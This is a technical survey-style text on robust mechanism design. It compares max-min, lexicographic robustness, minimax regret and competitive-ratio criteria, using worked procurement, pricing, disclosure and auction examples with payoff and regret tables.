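Suppose the buyer thinks all costs between 0 and 1/2 are equally likely. Without a worst-case requirement, her best schedule comes from a 1982 model by Baron and Myerson. Buying one more unit from a seller with cost c raises the rent of every seller with a lower cost. For this distribution, the extra rent makes the unit's effective cost 2c, so she buys 1 − 2c. At a cost of 1/2 she buys nothing, so her guarantee is 0. In the robust version, she follows the same schedule but never buys less than 1/2, the efficient quantity for the highest-cost seller.

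| Quantity bought at cost c | Payoff at c = 0 | Payoff at c = 1/4 | Payoff at c = 1/2 | Average under the conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 − c | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 3/4 − c/2 | 0.156 | 0.133 | 0.125 | 0.135 |
| 1 − 2c, but at least 1/2 | 0.188 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.146 |
| 1 − 2c | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0 | 0.167 |

The minimum quantity costs the buyer about 0.021 on average if her conjecture is right, and it raises her guarantee from 0 to 0.125.

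If demand might also be lower than she expects, a minimum quantity may not be enough. Suppose she conjectures that her marginal value is 1.3 − q, but it could be as low as 1 − q. The Baron–Myerson schedule with a floor would buy 1.3 units from a seller with zero cost and leave him a rent of 0.41. If demand turned out to be the lowest possible, her payoff would be 0.045, well below the 0.125 she could have guaranteed. Mishra and colleagues show that she should then buy less from sellers with intermediate costs, which reduces the rents of sellers with lower costs.

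If the good has a market, a regulator can also use the conjecture to choose between fixing the producer's price and fixing the quantity, which have the same highest guarantee. Under the conjecture, fixing the quantity does better when the planned markups over cost are large, and fixing the price does better when demand is very uncertain.

In *Robust Procurement* (2025), Mishra, Patil and Pavan interpret the two steps as an approval process. An expert who trusts her model designs the contract, but a regulator or senior manager who distrusts the model approves only designs with the highest guarantee. Oil and gas companies, for example, often require projects to remain viable at conservative prices.

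Dworczak and Pavan used the same two steps for persuasion in 2022. Their information designer does not know what her audience may learn from other sources. Suppose a firm's product is good with probability 1/4, and its revenue is √p when buyers believe that probability is p. If the firm discloses nothing, it earns 1/2. If it reveals the quality, it earns 1 a quarter of the time, or 1/4 on average. But another source might reveal the quality anyway, so every disclosure policy guarantees only 1/4. A firm that expects no other source would break the tie by disclosing nothing.

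The conjecture has no such role if the firm needs approval from a regulator who requires at least an even chance that the product is good. If the regulator had no other source of information, the firm's best test would pass all the good products and a third of the bad ones, so that a product that passes has exactly an even chance of being good. But slightly bad news from another source would block almost every approval, so this test guarantees nothing. Full disclosure guarantees approval a quarter of the time and is the only worst-case optimal policy.

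The seller whose buyer has a value between 1 and 100 is in the same position, because a price of 1 is her only worst-case optimal mechanism. Mishra and colleagues consider a looser first step that would help her. The designer keeps every design that secures a chosen fraction of the highest guarantee. If the seller accepts half of that guarantee and thinks all values are equally likely, she can charge 1 or 50 with equal probability. Her expected revenue is then at least 0.5 whatever the buyer's value, and about 13 on average across values, whereas a price of 1 always earns 1.

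The first step removes nothing when every design has the same guarantee. All the purchasing group's segmentations guarantee 0, so the group would choose the best one under its conjecture about the seller's outside option. This is the Bayesian approach, which requires the kind of prior that the group lacked.

### Dropping dominated designs

A designer without a conjecture can at least discard dominated designs. Börgers, Li and Wang apply this idea to auctions, and Mishra and Patil apply it to monopoly regulation.

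In the procurement example, the test removes the first three schedules. It removes the third because the buyer could buy an extra 0.1 units from every seller with a cost below 0.1, earning between 0.01 and 0.015 more from each of them and the same as before from everyone else. The schedule with the floor passes, since Mishra and colleagues prove that the designs their method selects are undominated.

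Many designs usually survive the test of being undominated. In the model of *Screening for Choice Sets* (2026), the undominated mechanisms are exactly those of a form that is optimal under some distribution of types, so the test leaves a candidate for each distribution the designer could defend. The plain Baron–Myerson schedule is undominated but guarantees nothing, so a designer who wants a guarantee has to impose it separately.

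In 2017 Börgers criticised a well-known max-min defence of auctions in which honest bidding is best whatever the others do, by showing that these auctions are dominated. He argued that a mechanism could let the participants reveal which environment they are in, and so do better in some environments without doing worse in others. Brooks and Du reply that a mechanism covering every possible environment would be too complicated for anyone to play as intended.

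### Ranking the second-worst case

A designer can also extend the pessimism of max-min beyond the worst state. In *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, Kambhampati (2026) gives the designer an ordered list of beliefs, each used only to break ties left by the earlier ones. If the first belief covers only states in which the chosen design does worst, the result is max-min. If the list also covers every state, the chosen design is undominated. The strictest version, which Kambhampati calls proper robustness, requires that states with lower payoffs come earlier in the list.

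Any properly robust design is optimal under the leximin rule, which compares designs by their lowest payoffs, then by their second lowest if those are equal, and so on. For a seller offering different qualities to buyers with finitely many possible values, exactly one mechanism is properly robust. It gives each buyer the efficient quality and charges the most that the incentive constraints allow. Pavan's *Robust Contract Design* restates the result for procurement, where proper robustness selects the efficient quantity at every cost.

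That is one of the two schedules that the buyer should reject when costs can take any value between 0 and 1/2. With finitely many costs, however, the efficient schedule does slightly better than 1/8. Suppose the possible costs are 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.50. The efficient schedule then earns 0.1375 from a seller with zero cost, while the schedule 3/4 − c/2 earns 0.1625. The efficient schedule earns 0.0003 more at a cost of 0.45, the same at 0.40 and 0.50, and less at the other eight costs. Leximin still selects it, because a gain in the second-worst state outweighs any loss in better ones.

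As the costs become more closely spaced, the advantage at the second-highest cost shrinks towards zero but still takes priority. At zero cost, the efficient schedule's payoff falls towards 0.125 and the other's towards 0.156. The schedule selected for each finite list of costs is undominated, but these schedules approach a dominated one. This does not contradict Kambhampati's theorem, which covers finitely many types. But how finely the costs are divided, which should not matter, determines whether the selected schedule is reasonable.

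The strict version does not always select an efficient design either. Kambhampati also considers a firm that can build a public good and charge residents for it. Suppose three residents each value it at either 0 or 1, and it costs 1.5. Building is worthwhile if at least two of them value it at 1. But if the firm always builds in those cases, no single resident's answer affects the decision when all three value the good, so the firm cannot charge anyone and loses 1.5. The properly robust mechanism builds with probability 3/7 when two residents value the good and for certain when all three do, which gives the firm a profit of about 0.21 in both cases. If the number of residents grows while the cost per resident and the share who value the good stay fixed, the chance of building falls towards zero unless everyone values it.

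Leximin also helps little when the seller has a good in stock and the buyer's value may be 0. If values come in steps of 0.01, all prices tie when the value is 0, so leximin next compares revenue from a buyer with value 0.01. A price of 0.01 earns the most from him, so leximin selects it, even if the buyer might pay up to 1. With finer steps, the price falls towards zero.

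## Choosing the informed planner to compare with

If a designer finds max-min uninformative and has neither the extra knowledge nor the conjecture needed to repair it, she can instead compare each design's payoff with that of an informed planner. She must first decide what the planner knows and which constraints the planner still faces. These decisions fix the benchmark payoff, so they affect the size of the regret and sometimes the choice of design.

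### Three benchmarks

The most demanding benchmark is the full surplus, or first best, which is all the gains from trade in the realised state. If several buyers compete for one good that costs nothing to supply, it equals the highest value any of them places on the good. Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes (2022), in *On the Robustness of Second-Price Auctions in Prior-Independent Mechanism Design*, use this benchmark partly because it is easy to compute. If honest bidding is every buyer's best choice, the seller can calculate the full surplus from the bids after the sale.

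The attainable benchmark, W*(s), is the payoff of a planner who knows the state but cannot stop the other parties from refusing or ignoring what she offers. With one buyer, it equals the full surplus. It is lower when the other side can keep some of the gains, as when the purchasing group's planner must leave the seller her no-information profit.

The known-distribution benchmark, or second best, is the expected payoff of a planner who knows the distribution of values but not the value drawn from it. If all values from 1 to 100 are equally likely, the full surplus averages 50.5, while a planner who knows only the distribution charges 50 and earns about 25 on average. A seller who happens to charge 50 has an average regret of about 25 against the full surplus and none against the known-distribution benchmark.

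Hartline generally prefers the known-distribution benchmark because it separates the loss from not knowing the distribution from the loss due to incentive and participation constraints, which a well-informed designer also faces. His survey gives an example with one buyer and one seller, each with a private value, in which a coin toss decides who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. This rule achieves at least half as much as the best rule for the actual distributions. The best proven guarantee relative to the full surplus is 1/e, or about 37 per cent.

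The guarantee of one half has a short proof when the two values are independent. No rule can give the buyer or the seller more on average than they get by making the offer. Without an outside subsidy, the total gains under any rule are therefore at most the buyer's payoff when he proposes plus the seller's payoff when she proposes. The coin toss yields at least half of that sum.

### When the choice makes no difference

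If a seller knows only the range of a buyer's value, her minimax regret is the same whether she compares her revenue with the full surplus or with the most she could earn if she knew the distribution of values. Anunrojwong and colleagues prove this for any number of buyers, provided that every joint distribution of values is possible.

The best mechanism for a known distribution earns at most the average full surplus, so a mechanism's regret against the known-distribution benchmark is never larger than its regret against the full surplus. But its largest regret is the same under both benchmarks. Under any distribution, its regret against the full surplus is the average of its regrets at individual values, so it is at most the regret at the worst single value. The ambiguity set also includes the distribution that puts all its weight on that value. A planner who knows this distribution knows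 the value and collects all of it, so the mechanism has the same regret against her as against the full surplus. For example, a price of 50 for values from 1 to 100 has a largest regret of 50 under both benchmarks, since both planners would collect 100 from a buyer with value 100.

This argument fails if the seller also knows that the buyers' values are independent draws from one distribution. A distribution without any spread then gives every buyer the same value, and a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, collects the full surplus. The difficult distributions must therefore have some spread, and the two benchmarks differ on those. Anunrojwong and colleagues solve this problem for the full surplus but not for the known-distribution benchmark, which is harder because Nature has to randomise over distributions. If Nature settled on one, the seller's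 best reply would match the benchmark exactly and leave no regret.

Past sales can also rule out distributions without spread. *Offline Learning of Reserve Prices from Censored Bids* (2026) considers a seller whose records omit bids below her old reserve price, the lowest price she would accept. For each distribution that fits the records, the paper measures regret against the best reserve price for that distribution.

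Suppose a seller must post one price for everyone. She knows that half of her buyers value the good at exactly 60 and that the others value it at less, but not how much less. Against the known-distribution benchmark, her best price is 40, with a largest regret of 20 per buyer. If the other buyers' value is just under 60, she earns 40 per buyer and the planner earns almost 60 by charging that value. If it is just under 40, she earns 20 and the planner almost 40. Against the full surplus, however, every price from 30 to 60 has the same largest regret, 30, because that benchmark includes revenue she could earn only by charging buyers different prices. It therefore gives her no reason to choose one of these prices over another.

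### Benchmarks that no design can reach

The effect of an unreachable benchmark is easy to isolate when the planner knows the state. For any benchmark payoff B(s),

B(s) − W(m, s) = [B(s) − W*(s)] + [W*(s) − W(m, s)]

The first bracket is the part of the benchmark that no design can achieve in state s, and it does not depend on m. If it is the same in every state, it raises every design's largest regret by the same amount, so their ranking does not change. If it varies, the states where it is largest can dominate the comparison.

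In the earlier example, a firm needs a regulator's approval. Its product is good with probability 1/4, and the regulator approves only if the chance that it is good is at least 1/2. Suppose there are two possible states. Either the regulator learns only from the firm, or another source reveals the product's quality anyway.

| Firm's policy | Chance of approval, no other source | Chance of approval, quality revealed | Largest regret against certain approval | Largest regret against attainable benchmark |
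|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose nothing | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Reveal the quality | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Pass all good products and a third of bad ones | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |

The third policy is as good as possible in both states, but it ranks equal to revealing the quality if both are compared with certain approval. When another source reveals the quality, every policy falls 3/4 short of certain approval, so the difference between the two policies in the other state does not affect their ranking.

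A large published regret may therefore reflect a demanding benchmark rather than a poor design. For independent buyers with values between 0 and 1, Anunrojwong and colleagues find that minimax regret against the full surplus falls from 0.368 with one buyer to 0.324 with two and 0.290 with ten, but never below about 0.282. They describe this floor as "purely the effect of the benchmark itself". This claim is too strong, because they also prove that regret against the known-distribution benchmark is at least 1/e², or about 0.135, for any number of buyers.

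Competition cannot remove this regret. Suppose that each of n buyers wants the good with probability 1/n and that everyone who wants it has the same value, which the seller does not know. The chance that exactly one buyer wants it is at least 1/e, however large n is. When only one does, the seller has no competing bids and faces a single buyer of unknown value, a problem whose minimax regret is also 1/e. Multiplying the probability by the regret gives the bound, 1/e².

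Computer scientists often compare a mechanism with a benchmark that depends on the realised values, and the result depends on which benchmark they pick. Hartline, Johnsen and Li (2020), in *Benchmark Design and Prior-independent Optimization*, optimise the benchmark itself. They show that the best mechanism for the best such benchmark also guarantees the largest share of the known-distribution benchmark. This gives a designer who thinks in terms of distributions a reason to use the known-distribution benchmark directly.

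### One family of criteria

Once the benchmark is fixed, max-min, regret and the competitive ratio all belong to a single family. For a number λ between 0 and 1, the designer solves

maxₘ minₛ [W(m, s) − λW*(s)]

At λ = 0 this is max-min. At λ = 1 the bracket is the negative of regret, so the designer minimises her largest regret. A design guarantees a share λ of the benchmark exactly when the bracket is at least zero in every state. Because benchmark payoffs are nonnegative, raising λ never increases the value of the problem, and the competitive ratio is the largest λ between 0 and 1 at which that value is at least zero.

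*Robust Auction Design with Support Information* uses this family to solve regret and ratio problems together. For one buyer with a value between a and b, and λ no greater than 1/ln(b/a), the best rule charges a with probability 1 − λ ln(b/a) and spreads the remaining probability over higher prices p with density λ/p. Expected revenue from a buyer with value v is

a − λa ln(b/a) + λ(v − a)

Subtracting λv leaves a − λa(1 + ln(b/a)), which is the same for every v. It equals zero when λ = 1/(1 + ln(b/a)), which is the competitive ratio. When λ is large enough, the seller stops charging a and draws a price between b·e^(−1/λ) and b with the same density. The table shows the results when a is 1 and b is 100.

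| λ | Prices charged | Revenue, v = 1 | Revenue, v = 10 | Revenue, v = 100 | Smallest share of benchmark | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (max-min) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1% | 99 |
| 0.18 (ratio) | 1 to 100 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 17.8 | 18% | 82 |
| 0.5 | 13.5 to 100 | 0 | 0 | 43 | 0 | 57 |
| 1 (regret) | 37 to 100 | 0 | 0 | 63 | 0 | 37 |

As λ rises, the seller gives up revenue from low-value buyers to earn more from high-value ones. Each of the three named criteria is best in its own column and poor in at least one other. For example, the seller who minimises regret may earn nothing, and the one who maximises the ratio has a largest regret more than twice the minimum possible.

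### Guaranteed shares in pricing

Eren and Maglaras (2008), in *Monopoly Pricing with Limited Demand Information*, show how a seller who knows only the range of customers' values can apply the ratio rule over a selling season without drawing the price at random. If customers arrive at a steady rate, charging each price for part of the season earns the same as a random price.

Suppose customers value the good at 1, 2, 5 or 10 and the season lasts 26 weeks. Under their formula, the seller charges 10 for five weeks, 5 for six weeks, 2 for five weeks and 1 for ten weeks. If one customer arrives each week and all of them value the good at 5, she sells nothing in the first five weeks and then earns 30 + 10 + 10 = 50. A planner who knew the value would have charged 5 throughout and earned 130. The seller earns 38 per cent of what the planner would, and this share is the same if all customers value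 the good at 1, all at 2 or all at 10.

Her share is never smaller in a mixed market than in these markets, where all customers have the same unknown value. If any value between 1 and 10 is possible, the guaranteed share falls to 1/(1 + ln 10), about 30 per cent.

The guaranteed share depends only on the ratio of b to a. It is 59 per cent when b is twice a and about 7 per cent when b is a million times a. To secure the same share at every value, the seller must give equal probability to the prices in each tenfold range, such as 1 to 10 and 10 to 100. As a approaches 0, the number of these ranges grows without limit and the share approaches 0. If the seller thinks the buyer may value the good at any amount down to zero, the ratio criterion therefore cannot distinguish between designs, because they all guarantee a ratio of zero, much as they all guaranteed zero under max-min.

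Competition raises the guaranteed share somewhat. When b is ten times a, *Robust Auction Design with Support Information* reports a share of 40 per cent with two independent buyers and 50 per cent with eight.

Eren and Maglaras prefer the ratio to max-min because a fully informed manager would also do badly if every customer had the lowest value. In their words, the ratio separates "bad market conditions" from "bad decisions".

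The ratio criterion also gives the seller a reason to collect evidence. With twenty evenly spaced prices over a tenfold range, the guaranteed share is 32 per cent. If she can try every price during the first tenth of the season and then choose freely, the share rises to 93 per cent, or to 90 per cent if she can only lower prices after the trial. These figures assume that even a brief trial reveals demand exactly, so they overstate what a real trial would achieve.

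### Guaranteed shares in procurement

In pricing, the guaranteed share vanishes when values have no positive lower limit. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2025), in *Procurement without Priors*, study a procurement problem where the share stays positive even though costs have no limits. The buyer's value for a quantity q is q^σ/σ, where σ lies between 0 and 1. A higher σ makes the quantity she wants respond more strongly to the price. The seller has a constant cost c per unit, and the buyer knows nothing about c.

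The buyer pays the seller a fixed share z of her own value for whatever quantity he supplies. He chooses q to maximise zq^σ/σ − cq, which gives

q = (z/c)^(1/(1−σ))

The buyer keeps the fraction 1 − z of her value. Dividing this by the full surplus at cost c, which a planner who knew c could collect by paying the seller only his cost, gives

(1 − z) z^(σ/(1−σ)) / (1 − σ)

The share the buyer secures does not depend on the cost c. It is largest at z = σ, where it equals σ^(σ/(1−σ)).

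When σ is 1/2, the buyer's value is 2√q and she pays √q. A seller with a unit cost of 1 supplies 1/4 of a unit, so the buyer gains 0.5 and the seller 0.25. The efficient quantity is 1, which gives a total surplus of 1. If the unit cost is 0.1, the buyer gains 5 and the seller 2.5, and the efficient surplus is 10. The buyer gets half of the efficient surplus whatever the seller's cost. As σ rises towards 1, her share falls towards 1/e.

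No other payment rule guarantees the buyer more. If the buyer offers a smaller share of her value for larger quantities, the seller is paid less for an extra unit than under a constant share, and for some cost the seller stops at a quantity where this hurts the buyer. Pavan explains the result in terms of scale. A varying share favours some quantities over others, and Nature picks a cost that leads to an unfavoured quantity.

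The guarantee is lower if unit costs can rise with quantity. The worst case is then a seller who can supply some units at no cost and pays a constant cost for each further unit. He keeps the whole payment for the free units, whereas the informed planner would pay nothing for them. For σ = 1/2, the buyer's best constant share falls to about 41 per cent of her value, and she secures about 41 per cent of the full surplus. She can secure about 46 per cent by randomising over shares.

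Bergemann and colleagues also use the known-distribution benchmark. The buyer knows the distribution of costs and can fit her share to it, but she may not use a more complicated rule. For σ = 1/2, she secures at least 46 per cent of what the best rule for that distribution would earn. Random shares secure the same percentage of the full surplus.

They considered max-min for this problem and rejected it. If the cost can be arbitrarily high, every rule that never pays more than the buyer's value guarantees her 0. Limiting the cost makes the guarantee positive but creates another problem. Suppose σ is 1/2 and the buyer assumes that the cost is at most 1, so that the surplus is at least 1. One worst-case optimal rule pays her whole value minus 1, which leaves her with exactly 1 at every cost up to 1. If the cost is 1.01, the surplus is only 0.99, so the seller refuses and she gets nothing, while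 a constant share would give her 0.495. If the cost is 0.1, the max-min rule still gives her 1, while the constant share gives her 5. Many other rules also attain the highest guarantee, so max-min does not pick out a simple one.

The authors limit this criticism to problems in which the unknown fact changes the size of the surplus. When the unknown fact concerns only people's beliefs, or how a buyer's values for several goods are related, max-min can give a precise and simple answer.

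### When to use each measure

Regret is an amount of money, so it grows with the scale of the problem and is bounded only if the amount at stake is limited. In the procurement example with σ = 1/2, the full surplus is 1/c and the regret of the constant-share rule is 1/(2c), which grows without bound as the cost c approaches zero. If the buyer assumes a lowest possible cost, her regret is bounded, but the best rule then depends on that assumption, much as the max-min rule depended on the highest cost.

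The ratio avoids this dependence, which makes it useful for a rule that must cover both small and large deals, as procurement rules often must. *Scale-robust Auctions* (2025) also proposes it as a natural way to compare auctions that do not rely on a prior. Hartline adds that online marketplaces and estate agents usually charge a percentage of the sale price, so a seller deciding whether to use one already thinks of its cost as a share.

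But a ratio changes with the choice of zero. Suppose a seller can sell her good to a dealer for 90 or to a private buyer for 100, and she sells to the dealer. She gets 90 per cent of the benchmark if we count revenue, but 0 per cent if we count only the gain over the dealer's offer. Her regret is 10 either way. Hartline's applications have a natural zero, such as no trade, but here both ways of counting are reasonable.

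The ratio is also unreliable when the benchmark can be close to zero and a design can make a loss. Suppose the planner can gain at most 0.01 in the bad state and 100 in the good state. A design that loses 1 in the bad state and earns 100 in the good state has a worst ratio of −100. It ranks below a design that earns 0.01 and 10, whose worst ratio is 0.1, although the first design's largest regret is 1.01 and the second's is 90. Constant shares avoid this problem in procurement because the buyer's payment shrinks along with her value, but a seller with a fixed cost cannot shrink her loss in this way.

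Regret is therefore the better criterion for a designer who can put a credible limit on the stakes and cares about the money she might lose. The ratio is better for a rule that must cover deals of very different sizes, provided that "no gain" has a clear meaning and losses stay in proportion when the possible gains are small.

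## Solving a regret problem: selling to a buyer of unknown value

A seller who can put a credible upper limit on what her buyer might pay can calculate exactly how to minimise her largest regret. *Pricing without Priors* (Bergemann and Schlag, 2007) solves the simplest case, in which she has one good, faces one buyer and knows only the range of his value. Suppose his value v lies between 0 and 1, where 1 can stand for any sum of money.

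The seller solves the problem in five steps. She writes down her regret for each price and buyer value, identifies the two possible errors, pricing too high and pricing too low, and randomises her price to even out her regret across values. She then finds a distribution of values that makes every price she might charge equally profitable, and checks that her random price and this distribution form a saddle point.

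### Two ways to get the price wrong

An informed planner would charge v and earn v. If the seller charges p, her regret is

- v − p if p ≤ v, because she sells too cheaply
- v if p > v, because she does not sell at all

A higher price p reduces the regret from selling too cheaply, which is at most 1 − p, when the buyer's value v is 1. But it increases the regret from losing the sale, which approaches p when v is just below p. The largest regret of a fixed price is therefore the larger of p and 1 − p. The best fixed price is 1/2, with a largest regret of 1/2.

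### Spreading the price

Nature can force a regret of 0.5 because it sees the price before it picks the value. Suppose the seller instead charges 4/9 or 2/3 with equal probability. A buyer with a value just under 4/9 never buys, so the regret is almost 4/9. A buyer with a value just under 2/3 buys half the time and pays 4/9, so the regret is almost 2/3 − 2/9 = 4/9. A buyer with value 1 always buys, at an average price of 5/9, so the regret is 4/9. Randomizing the price this way cuts the largest regret from 0.5 to about 0.444.

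More prices reduce the seller's largest regret further. With k equally likely prices, she does best when each price is (k + 1)/k times the one below it, and her largest regret is then (k/(k + 1))ᵏ. With ten prices between 0.39 and 0.91, it is 0.386. As k grows, it approaches 1/e, or about 0.368.

To find this limit directly, let the seller draw her price from a density g(p) that starts at some lowest price ℓ. Her regret at a value v above ℓ is v minus the average payment:

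v − ∫ p g(p) dp, integrated from ℓ to v

If regret is the same at every value v from ℓ to 1, its derivative, 1 − v g(v), must be zero there, so the price density is g(p) = 1/p. The density must integrate to 1 over this range, which requires ln(1/ℓ) = 1, so ℓ = 1/e.

Against a buyer with value v above 1/e, this random price earns v − 1/e on average, so the regret is always 1/e. If v is 0.8, for example, the buyer accepts any price up to 0.8. The price falls in that range with probability 1 + ln 0.8, or about 0.777, and averages about 0.556 when it does. Expected revenue is 0.777 × 0.556, or about 0.432, so the regret is 0.8 − 0.432, or about 0.368.

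The seller never serves a buyer whose value is below 1/e. Losing the sale costs her less than 1/e, so it does not raise her largest regret. To serve him, she would have to move some probability to lower prices, and she would then earn less from buyers with high values. Under max-min, by contrast, she sets the price at the lowest possible value.

### Proving that nothing does better

The random price leaves Nature indifferent between all values from 1/e to 1. To complete a saddle point, Nature needs a distribution of values that leaves the seller indifferent between all prices in the same range. A price p earns p × Pr(value ≥ p), and at the lowest price, 1/e, every buyer buys. Every other price must therefore earn 1/e too, which gives

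Pr(value ≥ x) = 1/(ex) for x between 1/e and 1

Under this formula, the value is exactly 1 with probability 1/e, about 37 per cent. Economists call this an equal-revenue distribution. A price of 0.5, for instance, sells with probability 0.736 and earns 0.368 on average.

The average value under this distribution is 1/e plus the integral of 1/(ex) from 1/e to 1. The integral is also 1/e, so the planner earns 2/e on average. No price earns the seller more than 1/e on average, and with one buyer every mechanism amounts to a random price. Her average regret is therefore at least 1/e under any mechanism, so some value must cause a regret of at least 1/e. The random price never causes a regret above 1/e, so it is optimal.

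Each side's probabilities serve only to keep the other side indifferent. That is why the seller charges 0.4 more often than 0.9, not because she thinks the lower price is more profitable.

The derivation assumed that the price has a smooth density and that prices and values share the same range. Anunrojwong and colleagues use similar assumptions to find candidate solutions for auctions, and point out that the final proof does not depend on them. A seller can verify a candidate, however she found it, by confirming that neither side can do better against the other.

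### The effect of the limits

The solution scales with the upper limit on the buyer's value. With a limit of 100, the lowest price and the largest regret are both 36.8. Zhang shows that every mechanism has infinite regret if there is no upper limit.

A seller who is unsure of the upper limit on the buyer's value is safer guessing too high than too low. Suppose the true limit is 100. If she assumes 120, she draws prices between 44.1 and 120, and her largest regret is 44.1, which is 7.4 above the lowest attainable. If she assumes 80, a buyer with value 100 pays her 50.6 on average, and her largest regret is 49.4, which is 12.6 above the lowest attainable.

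A lower limit a on the buyer's value helps the seller only if it exceeds 1/e of the upper limit b. When b is 100, the seller already charges at least 36.8, so knowing that the buyer will pay at least 30 does not help her. For higher lower limits, the pricing rule given earlier from *Robust Auction Design with Support Information* applies with λ = 1, and the regret is a ln(b/a) at every value. With values between 50 and 100, the seller charges 50 about 31 per cent of the time and otherwise draws a higher price, and her regret is 34.7. With values between 90 and 100, her regret is 9.5, while a fixed price of 90 has a largest regret of 10, so randomising reduces regret only slightly when the range is narrow.

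If the good costs c to supply, the seller can apply the same solution to the markup, because the planner's gain is v − c. With a cost of 20 and values up to 100, the gain is at most 80. She draws prices between 49.4 and 100, and her largest regret is 29.4.

### When the seller has a rough model of demand

A seller often knows more about a buyer's value than its range. In *Robust monopoly pricing*, Bergemann and Schlag (2011) find that a seller whose model distribution is roughly right charges less under either minimax regret or max-min than she would if she trusted the model completely. In a working-paper version, *Robust Monopoly Pricing* (2005), they state that minimax regret, unlike max-min, always yields a random price, and that the two criteria respond differently to greater uncertainty.

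Suppose that in the model 60 per cent of buyers value the good at 60 and 40 per cent at 100, but each buyer's true value may be up to 10 higher or lower. If the seller trusted the model, she would charge 60 and sell to everyone. Under max-min she charges 50, the highest price that everyone is certain to accept. To minimise her largest regret, measured against charging each buyer exactly his value, she charges 50 with probability 0.66 and spreads the remaining probability over prices p between 50 and 70 with density 1/p. The table shows the results per buyer.

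| Price | Revenue if the model is exact | Guarantee | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 24 | 56 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 36 |
| Random, 50 to 70 | 47.2 | 41.2 | 32.8 |

Both criteria now give usable answers. The price of 60 is risky because 60 per cent of buyers may value the good at slightly less than 60. The random price earns more than the price of 50 only if enough buyers value the good more than the model predicts. If every value is 10 higher than predicted, the random price earns 53.2.

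The two sellers also react differently when the possible error grows. With an error of at most 5, the max-min seller charges 55 and the regret-minimising seller draws a random price between 55 and 65. When the maximum error doubles to 10, the max-min seller cuts her price to 50, while the regret-minimising seller widens her range in both directions, so her highest price rises to 70.

### Selling to several bidders

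With several bidders, the seller can use competition to help set the price. In a second-price auction with a reserve, the highest bidder wins if his bid is at least the reserve, and he pays the reserve or the second-highest bid, whichever is larger. Each bidder does best by bidding his true value, whatever the others do.

Anunrojwong and colleagues consider all mechanisms with this property, for a seller who knows only that bidders' values are independent draws from one unknown distribution on [0, 1]. They prove that a second-price auction with a random reserve minimises her largest regret. The proof follows the same steps as for one buyer. Nature again uses an equal-revenue distribution, now drawing each bidder's value from it independently, and the seller's distribution of reserves must make that choice optimal for Nature.

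With two bidders, the reserve lies between 0.203 and 1 and has a median of about 0.49, compared with a median price of 0.61 with one buyer. The reserve falls as the number of bidders grows, because the second-highest bid does more to raise the price. The table compares the largest regrets of three kinds of second-price auction.

| Bidders | Random reserve | Best fixed reserve | No reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
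| 1 | 0.368 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.324 | 0.444 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.298 | 0.402 | 0.410 |
| 25 | 0.285 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| No limit | 0.282 | 0.368 | 0.368 |

Without a reserve price, the worst case is the earlier example with the value set to 1, where each of n bidders wants the good with probability 1/n. The seller earns nothing when exactly one bidder wants it. With two bidders, this happens half the time.

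A fixed reserve helps only a little, because Nature can put values just below it. The best reserve for two bidders is 1/3. Suppose each bidder then has value 1 with probability 1/3 and otherwise a value just under 1/3. The seller does not sell if neither bidder has value 1, and she earns only 1/3 if exactly one does. She earns 0.259 on average, while the highest value averages 0.704, so her regret is about 0.444.

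Randomizing the reserve price lowers this seller's largest regret more than adding bidders does. With a single buyer and a random price, her largest regret is 0.368, which is lower than with any finite number of bidders and a fixed reserve.

### When more bidders do not help

More bidders reduce the seller's largest regret only under some assumptions about how their values are related. Anunrojwong and colleagues compare five classes of distributions.

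In three of the classes, regret falls as the number of bidders grows, and it falls by the same amount in each class. One contains the independent draws already described. Another contains mixtures of such distributions, as when bidders' values are drawn independently from one distribution in a strong market and from another in a weak one. The third requires bidders to be interchangeable and their values to be affiliated, which roughly means that a high value for one bidder makes high values for the others more likely.

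The same random reserve is optimal in all three classes. Allowing mixtures does not raise worst-case regret, because regret under a mixture is the average of the regrets under its components, and at least one component must have regret at least as high as that average. Affiliation tends to bring the second-highest value closer to the highest, which helps the seller, so independence remains the worst case.

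If the seller allows every joint distribution of the bidders' values, regret stays at 1/e, the level for one buyer. Requiring only that the bidders be interchangeable does not lower it, because nature can pick one bidder at random, draw his value from the equal-revenue distribution and give everyone else a value of 0. All the bidders then look alike in advance, but only one of them wants the good. The seller does best to draw her reserve price p between 1/e and 1 with density 1/p, as she would for a single buyer.

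In practice, it matters whether one bidder's interest could mean that the others are not interested. If ten collectors each lack a different stamp from a series, a dealer selling one of those stamps has only one serious buyer, even if all ten attend her auction. If the bidders' values instead depend on a common resale market, a high value for one suggests high values for the others, and she can count on some competition.

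### When even the lowest bidder will pay a lot

A reserve is costly if every bidder is sure to value the good highly, because a seller who refuses a sale then gives up a substantial sum. *Robust Auction Design with Support Information* studies independent bidders whose values lie between a and b, and finds three cases that depend on a/b. With two bidders and an upper limit of 100, the cases are as follows:

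- If the lower limit is at most about 20, a second-price auction with a random reserve is optimal, and the lower limit does not affect it.
- If the lower limit is at least about 32, the seller should use a pooling auction with a random threshold.
- Between these limits, she should randomise between the two kinds of auction.

In a pooling auction, the highest bidder wins if his bid reaches the threshold. If no bid reaches it, the seller sells the good to a randomly chosen bidder at price a. Suppose values lie between 50 and 100 and the threshold is 70. With bids of 60 and 55, each bidder has an even chance of getting the good for 50, whereas the good would go unsold in an auction with a reserve of 70. With bids of 90 and 60, the higher bidder wins and pays 60.

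He pays 60 rather than 70 because of the incentive constraint. By bidding below the threshold, a bidder with value 70 would have an even chance of buying at 50, which is worth 10 to him. The seller must leave him at least that 10 when he bids honestly, so she can charge him at most 60. A pooling auction therefore earns more than a reserve when both bids are low and less when only one is high.

With two bidders and values between 50 and 100, the maximum regret is 21.6 for the best pooling auction and 25 for a second-price auction without a reserve. With one buyer and the same range of values, the best random price has a maximum regret of 34.7.

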